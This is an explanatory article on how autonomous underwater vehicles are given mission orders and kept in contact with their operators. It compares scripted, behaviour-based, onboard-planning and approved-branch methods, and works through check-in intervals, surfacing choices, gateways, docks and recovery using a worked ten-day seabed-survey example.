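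Even this method requires deciding what counts as reaching a waypoint. A current can push a vehicle wide of the waypoint, and the vehicle may then loop back to try again. Benjamin and colleagues therefore use a second, larger radius around the waypoint. The software counts the waypoint as reached if the vehicle is inside this radius and has started to move away.

In the survey, a plain script would take the vehicle through all of block C by hour 248, and the battery would run out two hours into the trip home. A departure time helps only if the planner chooses it well. If she allows 11 hours for the return and sets departure for hour 229, the vehicle will run out of power 3 kilometres from the ship. If she allows for a current of 0.75 metres per second and sets departure for hour 218, it will get home on time after surveying A, B and 44% of C. In still water, the earlier departure would lose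 no survey time, because the vehicle would have finished all three blocks by hour 211. Allowing for a current of 1 metre per second would move departure to hour 207 and cut four hours from block C even on a calm mission.

Unless the planner scripted a response to the unknown vessel, the vehicle continues along its lines and passes underneath. This may be harmless if the vessel is a yacht, but a vessel stopped in the middle of the sea may well have equipment on a cable below it.

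Scripts remain in use because they work when conditions match the plan. Sentry, a deep-sea survey vehicle operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, has a mission controller that follows predetermined steps. Sentry's engineers have found the controller reliable for this purpose. However, expert operators must write each mission by hand, and the controller cannot adapt to changes in the environment or the vehicle's condition.

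### Competing behaviours

MOOS-IvP, an open-source package for marine vehicles, replaces the list with a set of behaviours, small programs that each handle one aspect of the mission, such as following a line, holding a depth or avoiding another vessel. The planner gives each behaviour its settings and the conditions under which it runs. A "returning" mode, for example, might switch off the survey behaviour and switch on one that steers the vessel to the recovery point.

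The part of MOOS-IvP that makes decisions, called the helm, repeats the same cycle one to four times a second. It first works out which behaviours should be running. Each of these then gives a score to every combination of heading, speed and depth the vehicle could choose. The helm multiplies each score by the behaviour's weight, adds the results and picks the combination with the highest total:

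x* = arg max Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here x is a possible combination of heading, speed and depth, fᵢ(x) is the score that behaviour i assigns to x, and wᵢ is that behaviour's weight. The helm sends the selected combination, x*, to the vehicle's control system, much as the X300's back seat sends targets to its front seat.

Suppose the survey vehicle is heading north along a line and the unknown vessel is ahead. To keep the numbers small, this example lets the vehicle change only its heading. The survey behaviour has a weight of 100, the default in MOOS-IvP, and the weight of the avoidance behaviour rises as the unknown vessel gets closer.

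| Heading | Survey score | Avoidance score | Total if avoidance weight is 40 | Total if it is 100 | Total if it is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| North-east | 0.7 | 0.5 | 90 | 120 | 170 |
| East | 0.3 | 0.8 | 62 | 110 | 190 |
| South | 0.0 | 0.9 | 36 | 90 | 180 |

At a distance, with an avoidance weight of 40, north has the highest total, so the vehicle stays on its line. As it gets closer it turns north-east, and closer still it turns east. It never turns south, because east is nearly as good for avoidance and still allows some progress on the survey.

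Scoring every option avoids the problems of simpler methods. Some older systems follow only the most important behaviour and ignore the rest. Others average the behaviours' preferred headings. If those are north-west and north-east, the average is north, which may lead straight into the obstacle that both headings would have avoided.

A real helm has far more options to compare, so each behaviour approximates its scores with a set of simple linear pieces. In an example from Benjamin and colleagues, 251,001 possible choices need only 225 pieces when the software concentrates them where the scores change most. The solver then finds the option with the best total across these approximations. Benjamin had earlier demonstrated the method in *Interval Programming*, using a simulated underwater vehicle that crossed the paths of other moving vessels. By 2010 the package had run for several hundred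 hours in the water on vehicles including the REMUS 100, and Benjamin (2026) still teaches it at MIT.

The weakness of this method for mission orders is that it can trade any order off against the others, even fixed limits. In the middle case above, the vehicle chooses north-east, which has an avoidance score of only 0.5. If that score corresponds to passing 500 metres from the vessel, the vehicle has broken its 1,000-metre limit to stay near the survey line. Raising the avoidance weight makes this less likely, but the planner would have to test many combinations in simulation to be confident that no other behaviour could outweigh avoidance.

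MOOS-IvP handles certain absolute limits separately, through a behaviour called OpRegion that checks the vehicle's operating boundary, depth, height above the seabed and total running time. OpRegion produces no scores, so it doesn't steer the vehicle away from a limit, but it can trigger a stop once the vehicle breaks one. Stopping can make things worse, because if the current carries the survey vehicle over the boundary and its motor stops, it will drift another 65 kilometres in a day. A planner therefore needs a second behaviour that turns the vehicle back well before it reaches the boundary.

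The helm also chooses only the best action for the present moment. It can hold the vehicle on its line in a current, but it does not calculate how long the vehicle will need to finish block B and get home. The planner can set the battery charge at which the vehicle switches to its returning mode, but if she calculated that charge for still water, the vehicle will run out of power on the way back, just as it would with a script.

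### Planning on board

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California developed T-REX, the Teleo-Reactive Executive, to plan further ahead. The software builds its plans on board from high-level directives, so no one has to script them beforehand (Rajan, Py and Barreiro, 2013). People supply goals and a model of the vehicle, which lists the actions it can take, how long they last and what they require. In *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, McGann, Py and colleagues (2008) combined this planning with software that estimates the vehicle's situation from uncertain measurements.

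T-REX divides the work among several planners. The mission manager covers the whole mission and can take minutes to find a plan. It passes goals to a navigator, which plans about a minute ahead and takes about a second to do so. An executive at the bottom passes commands to the vehicle and does no planning.

The T-REX software keeps a timeline for each thing it tracks, such as position or the current command. Each timeline records what is true now and what the plan requires later. Rules in the model connect the timelines. For example, the vehicle must be at the surface, defined as a depth of 0.3 metres or less, to get a GPS fix. Every second, T-REX compares its timelines with the latest measurements. If the plan requires a GPS fix but the depth gauge reads 1 metre, T-REX replaces the expected depth with the measured one and looks for a plan that still works.

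Each planner must receive its goals early enough to act on them, but not so early that they are likely to change. At time τ, a planner that needs λ to find a plan and looks ahead by π receives the goals that start between τ + λ and τ + λ + π. At second 1,000, a navigator that needs 1 second to plan and looks 60 seconds ahead would receive the goals that start between seconds 1,001 and 1,061.

MBARI tested an early version of T-REX in Monterey Bay. In one mission the vehicle had to reach a point to the south, surface every 100 seconds and stay up for at least 40 seconds each time. T-REX repeatedly interrupted the journey, brought the vehicle up and then resumed until it arrived. The engineers chose this routine mission as a demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the software handles surprises. MBARI later used T-REX regularly for its science missions, according to *Towards deliberative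 control in marine robotics*, the chapter by Rajan and his colleagues.

In the ten-day survey, an onboard planner would notice the current when the first lines of block B took longer than expected. At hour 101 there are 139 hours left, and the trip home will take 22, which leaves 117 for mapping. If the vehicle keeps its lines as they are, it can finish B and 44% of C. This is the same result as the script with a well-chosen departure time, but no one had to guess the strength of the current before launch.

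The planner can do better if the orders allow it to turn the survey lines. If the lines run across the current, the vehicle makes 1.3 metres per second in both directions, and the mapping takes 15% longer than in still water instead of 33%. The vehicle can then finish B and 78% of C. However, it must point 30 degrees into the current to hold its track, which skews the sonar image, and a surveyor who needs precise measurements might refuse to allow this. At least in this example, whether the vehicle may turn its lines affects the result more than the choice between a good script and a planner.

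The planner could respond to the unknown vessel by staying at least 1,000 metres from it, surveying other lines and returning later, but only if its model includes vessels and the sonar can locate them. If the model left out currents, the planner would keep producing schedules that the vehicle could not meet. Whoever approves the mission can check the goals, the model and the limits, but cannot read in advance the plan that the vehicle will follow.

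### Goals with approved branches

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School base their method on what a human can check. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* aims to give commanders confidence that a vehicle will do what they ordered and not do what they forbade. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) developed the method for both civil and military vehicles in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*. "Ethical" here also covers ordinary safety limits, such as staying clear of shipping lanes.

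The planner first divides the mission into a few goals that the vehicle already knows how to carry out, then attaches constraints to each goal or to the whole mission. Every goal can end in success, failure or because the vehicle is about to break a constraint. The planner writes down which goal comes next in each case, and a person approves the result. For the survey, the orders might read:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | If a constraint is about to break |
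|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map block A | Goal 2 | Goal 5 | Goal 2 |
| 2. Map block B | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 3 |
| 3. Map block C | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Map any lines missed earlier | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery point | Mission complete | Surface and signal | Surface and signal |

The orders cannot contain loops, so every mission ends. This also keeps the number of possible outcomes small. These five goals can play out in 93 ways, and a patient person could review them all before launch. Each extra block added in the same pattern roughly doubles that number.

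Before anyone approves the orders, a logic program checks them for mistakes, such as goals the vehicle can never reach. It also checks that the vehicle has the equipment to carry out every goal and detect when it is about to break any constraint. If the survey vehicle cannot measure its distance from a ship, the program should reject the 1,000-metre limit before launch, provided someone has described the vehicle's sensors correctly.

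When the vehicle detects the unknown vessel in block B, it moves on to block C and returns for the missed lines under goal 4. A low battery triggers the same branch, since each goal has only one exit for all constraint violations. But the battery constraint also applies to goals 3 and 4, so the vehicle leaves each one immediately and heads home.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on time limits to end goals that take too long. Suppose the planner allowed 80 hours for block B, which should have taken 70, and the current slows the vehicle. It runs out of time with 86% of the block mapped, treats the goal as failed and goes home. It arrives at hour 203 with 37 hours to spare and no data from block C. The planner had told the vehicle to go to goal 5, the return home, if the survey of block B failed. She was thinking of a broken sonar, which would make carrying on pointless. If she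 had also considered a slow survey, she could have sent the vehicle on to block C.

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues argue in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* that constraints such as forbidden zones, time limits and actions that require permission let people supervise a vehicle without constant communication. For a submerged vehicle, an action that requires permission is in practice forbidden until the next contact. The vehicle would probably never carry out an order to inspect the unknown vessel "only with approval", because the vessel could leave before the vehicle next contacted its operator.

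So far, the evidence for the method comes mainly from simulation. The school's Aries vehicle carried out missions in Monterey Bay with branches for success and failure, but the researchers added the third branch, for constraints, after those experiments. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a study prepared for the arms maker Raytheon, applied the approach to four naval scenarios. For each one, researchers write the orders, check their logic and then run them in simulation.

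### How orders go wrong

Sometimes a vehicle keeps pursuing a goal that is no longer useful. The survey orders call for 95% coverage of each block. If the current pushes the vehicle off its lines, it leaves small gaps all over block B and may spend a day going back to fill them while block C remains untouched. The cable company would much rather have most of C surveyed than the gaps in B filled. A planner can prevent this with a rule that ends work on a block when another hour would add less than, say, half a per cent of its area. In still water, an hour normally adds about 1.4% of block B.

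Constraints that make sense separately may also be impossible to obey together. Suppose the corridor home is 1.5 kilometres wide and the unknown vessel has moved to the middle of it. The vehicle can pass at most 750 metres from the vessel while staying in the corridor, so to get past it must either leave the corridor or break the 1,000-metre limit. With MOOS-IvP, the weights would determine what the vehicle does, possibly in a way that no one intended. An onboard planner would find no valid route. In the Naval Postgraduate School's method, the vehicle would follow its constraint branch, which in the example above would have it surface and signal near a ship it was supposed to avoid. A check of the orders on shore may miss the conflict because it depends on where the vessel is. The orders should say which constraint gives way, and here it would probably be better to leave the corridor for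 a few hundred metres if the water outside is safe.

The people writing the orders cannot list every situation. A stationary vessel might be fishing, and the vehicle might run into its net. The motor would run normally, but the vehicle would not move, and a script or planning software would record only that it was late for the next waypoint. General limits can catch some of these problems even if no one thought of nets. For instance, the orders could end the current task and start a fallback action whenever the vehicle uses full power for ten minutes without moving.

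Information also goes out of date during a ten-day mission. The forecast used to plan the survey might have been good for the first three days but useless by the fifth, when the vehicle reached block B. An area that was closed for a naval exercise may have reopened, or fishing boats may have moved into one that was empty at launch. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* notes that routes planned from existing maps often become outdated or unworkable partway through. Each piece of information that matters should have an expiry time and an instruction for what to do afterwards. MOOS-IvP has a setting for the maximum age of the data a behaviour relies on. When a forecast expires, the vehicle could rely on its own measurements of the current instead. An expired closure should probably stay in force, since entering a closed area by mistake is worse than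 missing part of the map.

### How much to leave to the vehicle

The main argument for wide discretion is that communication is slow. In the vehicle networks that Benjamin and colleagues describe, information takes 10 to 30 minutes to pass between a vehicle and its operators, so people can adjust the mission about once an hour at best, and sometimes only once a day. A vehicle following a whale or a short-lived change in the water has to react without them. A script also cannot weigh short-term gains against the needs of the rest of the mission, which Rajan and colleagues say vehicles' software needs to do as they become reliable enough to stay out for longer.

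Companies are now selling this kind of discretion to navies. The defence firm Metron is developing a vehicle called Lancet for the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. In Ocean News' *Persistence, Reach & Payload Delivery*, a promotional article, the company says its software can replan without human intervention and has more than 1,000 hours in the water on missions with little or no communication. The company does not say how often the software had to change a plan in those hours or how well the changes worked. In a demonstration scheduled for March 2027, Lancet is due to travel 1,400 nautical miles on its own at a depth of more than 200 metres. This should provide better evidence, though a long transit will test endurance and navigation more than judgement.

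One reason to keep orders narrow is responsibility. The Naval Postgraduate School researchers argue that a commander can answer for a vehicle's actions only if she could reasonably foresee them. They therefore oppose using artificial intelligence to decide the overall course of a mission, because no one can test all the plans it might produce. Predictable routes also have practical advantages. Scientists who survey the same seabed every year want the vehicle to follow the same lines each time. Navies assign areas and depths to their submarines to prevent collisions, and a vehicle that takes an unplanned detour could enter an area assigned to another vessel.

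The two positions can be combined. The same researchers accept artificial intelligence within a single goal, because the goal must still end in one of the three approved ways and a time limit stops it from running forever. In the survey, a planner like T-REX could arrange the lines within block B, while the approved branches would control what happened afterwards.

How much discretion to give the vehicle should depend mostly on how much harm a mistake could do. If it changes the direction of its survey lines and the sonar images come out badly, the company loses some data and can send the vehicle out again. If it follows an unknown vessel to identify it, it could provoke a confrontation with another country, and no one could call it back. Letting it change its survey lines but forbidding it to follow other vessels gives it most of the freedom it needs to deal with the current. A mistake by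 an armed vehicle could do much more harm, and the decisions it may not make include whether to attack.

### Orders in plain language

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, might let a commander write orders in ordinary sentences and have software convert them into goals and constraints. The Defense Innovation Unit is seeking a similar plain-language system, called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that can assign tasks to whole fleets of vehicles of any make, Marine Technology Magazine reported in early 2026. Companies develop prototypes in a series of short rounds as part of a $100 million challenge. The announcement describes what the Pentagon hopes to buy and provides no evidence that such a system works at sea.

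Researchers are moving in the same direction. Xu and colleagues report that language models, including some that also interpret images, have extended underwater autonomy towards higher-level reasoning and breaking down tasks, but they stress that these abilities remain tied to physical limits such as energy, currents and the quality of the vehicle's sensors. For example, a model could produce a sensible-sounding plan for block C that the battery cannot support. Their paper reviews the field, so it is better evidence of what researchers are attempting than of how reliably a vehicle would carry out orders written this way.

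A convincing trial would compare the orders a language model wrote with what the commander meant, and count the errors a human reviewer missed. It would also need to include situations the commander's sentence did not cover, such as the unexpected current. In the meantime, the safest use of a language model is probably to draft orders on shore in one of the structured forms above. A person could then review the goals, limits and branches, and a program could check their logic, before launch.

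## Choosing when and where to make contact

For a mission like the ten-day survey, the planner also has to specify in the orders when the vehicle will be in contact. The vehicle can surface or pass near a communications relay. Either takes time and energy and may reveal the vehicle, so the planner needs a reason for each contact. The vehicle may need a position fix or new orders, it may have data to deliver, or its operators may want to confirm that it is still working.

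These needs require different amounts of contact. To get a GPS fix, the vehicle has to raise an antenna above the water, but it doesn't have to transmit. It can also receive new orders without transmitting. Delivering data usually takes longest. It can often wait, since a seabed map will be just as useful next week, but the position of a mine may matter within the hour. Proof that the vehicle has survived fits in a single acoustic packet, and it limits the search area if the vehicle is later lost. A vehicle that travels at 3 knots and reports every 12 hours could be 67 kilometres from its last known position by the time it misses a report. If no one knew its route, searchers would have to cover about 14,000 square kilometres.

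### How position error grows

On a straight run at constant speed, a vehicle's dead-reckoning error grows in proportion to the distance since the last fix, according to *Planning of unmanned underwater vehicle surfacing events* (2026), a US patent. The time before a vehicle uses up its tolerance is therefore:

t = E / (p × v)

A vehicle can travel for a time E/(pv) before its position error reaches the limit, where E is the largest acceptable error, p is the error as a share of distance travelled, and v is the speed. At 3 knots (5.56 kilometres per hour) with an error of 0.5 per cent, a vehicle reaches a 500-metre limit after 100 kilometres, or 18 hours. At 0.1 per cent, it can go 500 kilometres, or 90 hours. According to the patent, typical underwater systems have an error near 0.1 per cent, but the figure can exceed 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, the vehicle would reach the limit in four and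 a half hours.

The patent's percentages give the radius of a circle that contains the vehicle half the time, so after 18 hours there is an even chance that the 0.5 per cent vehicle is more than 500 metres from its estimated position. If the errors follow a bell curve, as the patent assumes, a circle that contains the vehicle 95 per cent of the time is about 2.1 times as wide. A planner who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the vehicle is within 500 metres of its estimated position needs a fix after 8.7 hours at 0.5 per cent, or 43 hours at 0.1 per cent.

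The low percentages also depend on measuring speed over the seabed. A Doppler velocity log does this by bouncing sound off the bottom, but it works only up to a certain height above the seabed. Higher up, the vehicle may be able to measure only its speed through the water, and a current can carry it sideways without its instruments detecting the drift. A current of 0.1 metres per second moves the vehicle 360 metres in an hour and the full 500 metres in 83 minutes.

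Surfacing is a poor way to correct position error for a vehicle that works very deep, because currents move the vehicle as it descends again. At 1 metre per second, it takes 100 minutes to return to 6,000 metres, and a weak current of 0.1 metres per second could move it 600 metres in that time. *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2023), a review, concludes for this reason that sending one member of a team up for a position fix reduces error less than keeping a surface vehicle overhead.

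Some vehicles can correct their position estimates without surfacing by comparing the depths they measure with a map of the seabed. *Enabling Persistent Autonomy for Underwater Gliders with Ocean Model Predictions* reports several field trials of this method with gliders. The method relies on hills and slopes in the seabed, so it helps little where the bottom is flat.

Navigation will probably limit more missions as endurance improves. *Comms and Control* (Marine Technology News, 2026) describes Cellula Robotics' Envoy, a fuel-cell vehicle that covered more than 2,000 kilometres in 385 hours without surfacing. On a straight run of that length, a navigation error of 0.1 per cent would put a vehicle 2 kilometres off, and an error of 0.5 per cent would put it 10 kilometres off.

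### What a check-in schedule costs

Suppose the vehicle has a check-in window, a period fixed before launch in which it tries to exchange messages, every 12 hours. If it spends 10 minutes at the surface each time, it is exposed for 1.4 per cent of the mission. A recall order issued at a random moment waits 6 hours on average and 12 at worst. For any interval T and window length d:

exposure = d / T

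average wait = T / 2

longest wait = T

The exposure multiplied by the average wait is always half the window length, d/2, whatever the interval, so halving the wait doubles the exposure. A planner can reduce one without increasing the other only by shortening the window. The table assumes a 10-minute window, a speed of 3 knots and a position error of 0.5 per cent.

| Interval | Time exposed | Average wait for a recall | Longest wait | Distance between fixes | Position error by the next fix |
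|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5.6% | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 17 km | 83 m |
| 6 hours | 2.8% | 3 hours | 6 hours | 33 km | 167 m |
| 12 hours | 1.4% | 6 hours | 12 hours | 67 km | 333 m |
| 24 hours | 0.7% | 12 hours | 24 hours | 133 km | 667 m |
| 48 hours | 0.35% | 24 hours | 48 hours | 267 km | 1,333 m |

These waiting times are correct only if every contact succeeds. If one attempt in five fails at random, the average wait on the 12-hour schedule rises from 6 hours to 9, and 4% of recall orders take more than a day to reach the vessel.

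A planner can use the same model to choose the interval. Let a be the number of hours of delay to a recall that she would accept to avoid one surfacing, and M the average number of hours between recalls. The combined cost of surfacing and waiting is lowest when:

T = √(2aM)

If she expects one recall every 30 days (720 hours) and considers a surfacing as bad as six minutes' delay, the best interval is 12 hours. In an area with hostile patrols, she might consider it as bad as an hour's delay, and the best interval becomes 38 hours. By then the vehicle in the table would be about a kilometre off course, so it would need another way to correct its position. Both inputs are guesses, but reviewers of the mission can at least see and dispute them.

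The check-in interval also determines how much control a human has over the vehicle. On the 12-hour schedule, a person can change the vehicle's orders twice a day. If the vehicle detects something unexpected midway between two windows, its operators find out 6 hours later. They can reply immediately if they decide within the 10-minute window, but if they have to consult a superior, the reply waits for the next window, 18 hours after the event. For an event just after a check-in, the wait could be nearly 24 hours.

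People on shore can control decisions that can wait half a day, such as whether to extend a survey, but they can't stop the vehicle from hitting a net or call off an attack that starts an hour after it dives. In those cases, the people in control are those who wrote and approved the vehicle's orders. Anyone who claims that a human remains in control should say how long a new order can take to reach the vehicle and whether someone will be on duty to send it.

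### The glider routine

*Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the regular contact schedule of the Slocum, a common commercial glider. It surfaces every few hours, floats for 5 to 10 minutes while it sends its measurements by satellite, receives instructions and dives again. How long it floats depends on how much data it has to send.

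The link often fails in bad weather, and several transfers in a row may be lost. The glider then follows the last instructions it received, which may be badly out of date. It does the same if no pilot is available. A glider surfaces several times a day for months, so pilots cannot attend every contact, and even partial supervision accounts for about 18% of a campaign's cost.

Pilots usually set a waypoint several dives away, and the glider aims straight at it after each surfacing. Darvariu and colleagues built a system called GALE to make better use of each contact. While the glider sends its data, GALE simulates many possible dives in different directions, allowing for errors in the forecast of currents and in the glider's movement. It then sends the heading with the shortest expected time to the goal. In a crosscurrent, that heading may be 30 degrees to one side of the goal.

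GALE piloted gliders through two North Sea deployments totalling about three months and 1,000 kilometres. In one deployment, it shortened the path by a statistically significant 9.55% compared with aiming straight at the waypoint. The best results in simulation were a 16.51% shorter path and 9.88% less time. GALE can take over while a human pilot sleeps, but its instructions still travel over the satellite link, so if several transfers in a row fail, the glider is left with an old plan, just as it would be with a human pilot.

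A regular schedule has the large advantage that people on shore know when a vehicle is overdue. But the vehicle has to surface wherever it is at the scheduled time, which may be in a shipping lane, and an opponent who sees it surface twice may be able to predict the third time. Shifting each contact window by a random amount makes prediction harder. If the list of shifts is stored both on the vehicle and on shore, people on shore still know when to expect contact.

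### Surfacing where and when it makes sense

In *Optimizing Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Surfacing Using a Poisson Process*, Jimenez, Bays and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing surfacing points based on how busy the water is and how lost the vehicle is likely to be. The patent on surfacing events describes a method of this kind step by step.

The software starts with a map of past ship traffic, built from the identification signals that larger vessels broadcast. For each possible surfacing point, it estimates N, the number of vessels expected within a set radius while the vehicle is up. The chance that there are none is:

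V = e^(−N)

The software discards any point where V is below a limit the user chooses. In the patent's example, the limit is 0.7 for a radius of 500 metres and five minutes at the surface, which corresponds to 0.36 expected vessels. The software then considers routes through the remaining points. On each leg, it blurs the traffic map by the position error the vehicle will have built up, because a vehicle that is 3 kilometres off course may surface in a lane it meant to avoid. Each leg's score is its length divided by the blurred V at its end. The software adds up the scores, multiplies the sum by the number of legs to discourage unnecessary surfacings, and picks the route with the lowest result.

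For example, a 40-kilometre leg that ends where V is 0.7 has a weighted length of 57. A 51-kilometre leg to a point where V is 0.9 has the same weighted length, so the method would accept a detour of up to 11 kilometres to surface in quieter water.

The patent reports results for a simulated area 150 kilometres square:

| Position error | Surfacings | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of distance | 3 | 136.40 km |
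| 10% | 3 | 143.87 km |
| 20% | 7 | 159.69 km |

With a navigation error of 10 per cent, the vehicle went further to find quieter water for its fixes. At 20 per cent, it surfaced several times in quick succession before passing busy areas, so that its position estimate would be accurate when it next had to surface near traffic. These errors are unrealistically large, since a vehicle with a good navigation system would surface at most once on so short a trip. The results therefore show that the method produces sensible behaviour, but not how much it would benefit a real vehicle.

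The risk limit in the example is also very loose. If V were exactly 0.7 at each of three surfacings, the chance of meeting no vessel within 500 metres at any of them would be only 34%. Small fishing boats and warships often do not broadcast their identity, so the true traffic may be heavier than the map shows. A patrol searching for the vehicle will not follow past traffic patterns.

A vehicle could decide when to surface during the mission instead of committing to points planned before launch. *Dynamic programming with incomplete information to overcome navigational uncertainty* (Beeler, Bellinger and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple simulation in which a submarine took a GPS fix whenever the expected penalty for moving on exceeded the penalty for the fix. Hitting an island carried a penalty of 100 points, so a move with a 2% chance of ending on one had an expected penalty of about 2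 points, and the submarine would take a fix if the penalty for doing so was lower than that. This approach was safer than standard planning that ignored uncertainty, and it could also reduce the total penalty for measurements. However, it relies on the vehicle estimating its own error correctly. A vehicle with a faulty compass may calculate that it is on course and stay submerged.

A team can also use event-based surfacing. In *Coordination of multi-agent systems via asynchronous cloud communication* (2017), each vehicle chooses when to surface and exchanges information, including promises about its future behaviour, through a shared server, so the vehicles do not all have to be at the surface at once.

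If a vehicle surfaces only when necessary, people on shore do not know when to expect contact and cannot judge whether a silence indicates a problem. A planner can fix this by adding a deadline. For example, the planner might order the vehicle to surface when its estimated position error reaches 400 metres, and no later than 18 hours after its last contact.

### Buoys and gateways

A vehicle can also make contact through a buoy that it tows at the surface. Rear Admiral Douglas Adams, who runs the US Navy's undersea warfare programmes, said that underwater vehicles still have to rise to periscope depth for most transmissions (Defense One's *Uncrewed battle groups?*). A towed buoy carries the antenna on a cable, so the vehicle can stay deeper. The cable adds drag, limits how sharply the vehicle can turn and may catch on fishing gear, and the buoy can leave a visible wake. A GPS fix taken this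 way gives the buoy's position rather than the vehicle's, but with 100 metres of cable the difference matters little if the vehicle's position only has to be known to within 500 metres.

A vehicle can load a message into a buoy, release it and move away before the buoy transmits. If the buoy waits two hours, a vehicle travelling at 3 knots will be 11 kilometres away. A simple expendable buoy cannot pass back a reply, and a small vehicle can carry only a few, so these buoys suit important reports better than routine check-ins.

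A gateway can stay at the surface for the whole mission. Three companies demonstrated one for the US Navy at the LANTERNFISH 2026 exercise in Monterey, California, and Little Creek, Virginia. Ocean News published their account in *Integer Technologies, Bedrock Ocean & Liquid Robotics Demo Autonomous Undersea Systems*. Bedrock's underwater vehicles surveyed the seabed around mock infrastructure, then surveyed it again and detected a change the organisers had introduced. Integer's software condensed each vehicle's progress, health and remaining energy into short updates. The vehicles sent these by sound to a Wave Glider, a wave-propelled surface craft, which relayed them to shore by satellite so that operators could follow the mission while the vehicles stayed submerged.

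The companies give no figures for how many updates arrived or how late they were, so the demonstration shows that the chain can work but not how reliable it is. A gateway can cut the wait for an order from hours to perhaps a minute while the vehicle is in range, but staying in range keeps the vehicle within a few kilometres of an object that anyone can see.

A gateway can also provide position fixes. An ultra-short baseline (USBL) system has several receivers close together and works out a vehicle's direction from small differences in when a sound reaches each one. The travel time gives the distance. In *BIND-USBL*, Kedia, Makam and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of surface vessels that took turns sending such fixes to underwater vehicles. Accuracy depended on the interaction between survey size, acoustic coverage, team make-up and the vessels' formation, so a planner can't judge it from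 the number of surface vessels alone. The review of cooperative localization also warns that the failure of an aiding vehicle can compromise the whole mission.

### Seabed nodes and docks

Equipment on the seabed can provide contact without leaving anything at the surface. In 2025 the British companies ecoSUB Robotics and Sonardyne demonstrated a seabed node that holds a small underwater vehicle in a launch tube. Marine Technology News reports that the node and vehicle can lie dormant for long periods until an acoustic signal or a preset trigger wakes the vehicle. The vehicle then switches on the node, releases itself and leaves the tube without having had a GPS fix. The node sends it position updates at ranges up to 600 metres.

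At a demonstration led by the University of Plymouth in June 2026, an ecoSUB vehicle and one from another maker, Seaber, navigated at the same time using only the seabed nodes. Separately, the surface vessel PIONEER used its own USBL system to track and control an ecoSUB vehicle.

The companies envisage networks of four nodes covering a wide area. With a radius of 600 metres, one node covers 1.1 square kilometres, and four that do not overlap cover 4.5. A vehicle travelling at 3 knots crosses the full width of one circle in 13 minutes. The nodes are therefore well suited to guarding a harbour entrance or part of a pipeline, but a vehicle sent further away must rely on dead reckoning once it leaves the covered area. If a preset trigger can launch a vehicle from a dormant node, the last human decision about the launch may have been made months earlier, when someone chose the trigger.

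A dock offers more than other contact points if the vehicle can get into it. The dock's position is known, so the vehicle can correct its navigation when it arrives. It can also recharge, and an optical link at 5 megabits per second would unload a gigabyte of data in 27 minutes. If the dock has a cable to shore, operators can send new orders without rushing to finish before the vehicle dives.

Entering a dock is difficult because the vehicle has to sense the entrance accurately and steer into it while the current pushes it aside. In the few harbour trials of fixed docks with published success rates, vehicles docked on about 60% of attempts, or 90% of the time when allowed five attempts. A planner should reserve enough energy for several attempts and for going elsewhere if they all fail.

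### Arranging a rendezvous

Meeting a ship, a submarine or another vehicle is harder than reaching a fixed dock because both sides may be in the wrong place. They have to arrange the meeting while they can still communicate. On land, two robots in *iHERO* (2024) that are exploring with scarce communication agree on the time and place of their next meeting before they part. Veronika Yordanova's Synchronous Rendezvous method, described in *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019), schedules meetings during a mission so that underwater vehicles hunting mines can share what they have found and adapt their plans.

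The choice of meeting place has to allow for error in the vehicle's estimated position. A vehicle that travels at 3 knots with a position error of 0.5 per cent of distance travelled will, a day after its last fix, be within about 1.4 kilometres of its estimated position 95% of the time. The other vessel must be able to detect the vehicle at that distance, or the vehicle must get a fix shortly before the meeting. The place should also be away from heavy traffic and from water where sound travels poorly.

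The time needs a tolerance as well. In the ten-day survey, the 60-kilometre trip to the recovery ship takes 11 hours in still water. A current of 0.25 metres per second would lengthen the trip to 13.3 hours if it ran against the vehicle, or shorten it to 9.5 hours if it ran in the same direction. A ship that waited from hour 10 to hour 12 could miss the vehicle in either case. The ship could wait longer, or the vehicle could plan to arrive early and hold position nearby, although this would use more energy.

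The ship and the vehicle then have to recognise each other. Whichever transmits first reveals its presence, so a planner will often have the ship call and the vehicle answer only if it hears the right code. Changing the code for each meeting prevents someone who has recorded the ship's call from using it later to attract the vehicle. A flashing light helps a recovery crew find the vehicle at night, but it also makes the vehicle easier for others to find.

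The orders also need an alternative point, in case fishing boats or bad weather make the first one unusable. It should be far enough away to avoid the same problem and close enough to reach on the remaining battery. A point 20 kilometres away would take the survey vehicle under four hours to reach in still water, which its 10-hour reserve would cover. If no one is there either, the vehicle takes its fallback action.

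### Recovery by submarine

The US Navy has been trying to recover underwater vehicles through a submarine's torpedo tube, without help from divers or a surface ship. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who then led its submarine force, said the crew had to fit a 12-inch-wide vehicle into a 21-inch-wide tube while both the submarine and the water were moving. The effort took a year and succeeded after 30 tries, according to his account in Defense One.

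Cole (2025) writes in *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations*, the Navy's own report, that a REMUS 600 failed several times to get back into the submarine Delaware's tube in a Norwegian fjord in February 2025. A surface support vessel picked it up, and technicians found damage to a critical part. The Navy shipped the vehicle to the United States, replaced the part and sent it back. Later in the deployment, the same vehicle completed three sorties of 6 to 10 hours each, without divers for launch or recovery. The support vessel in effect served as an alternative meeting point in February, and without it the Navy might have lost the REMUS 600.

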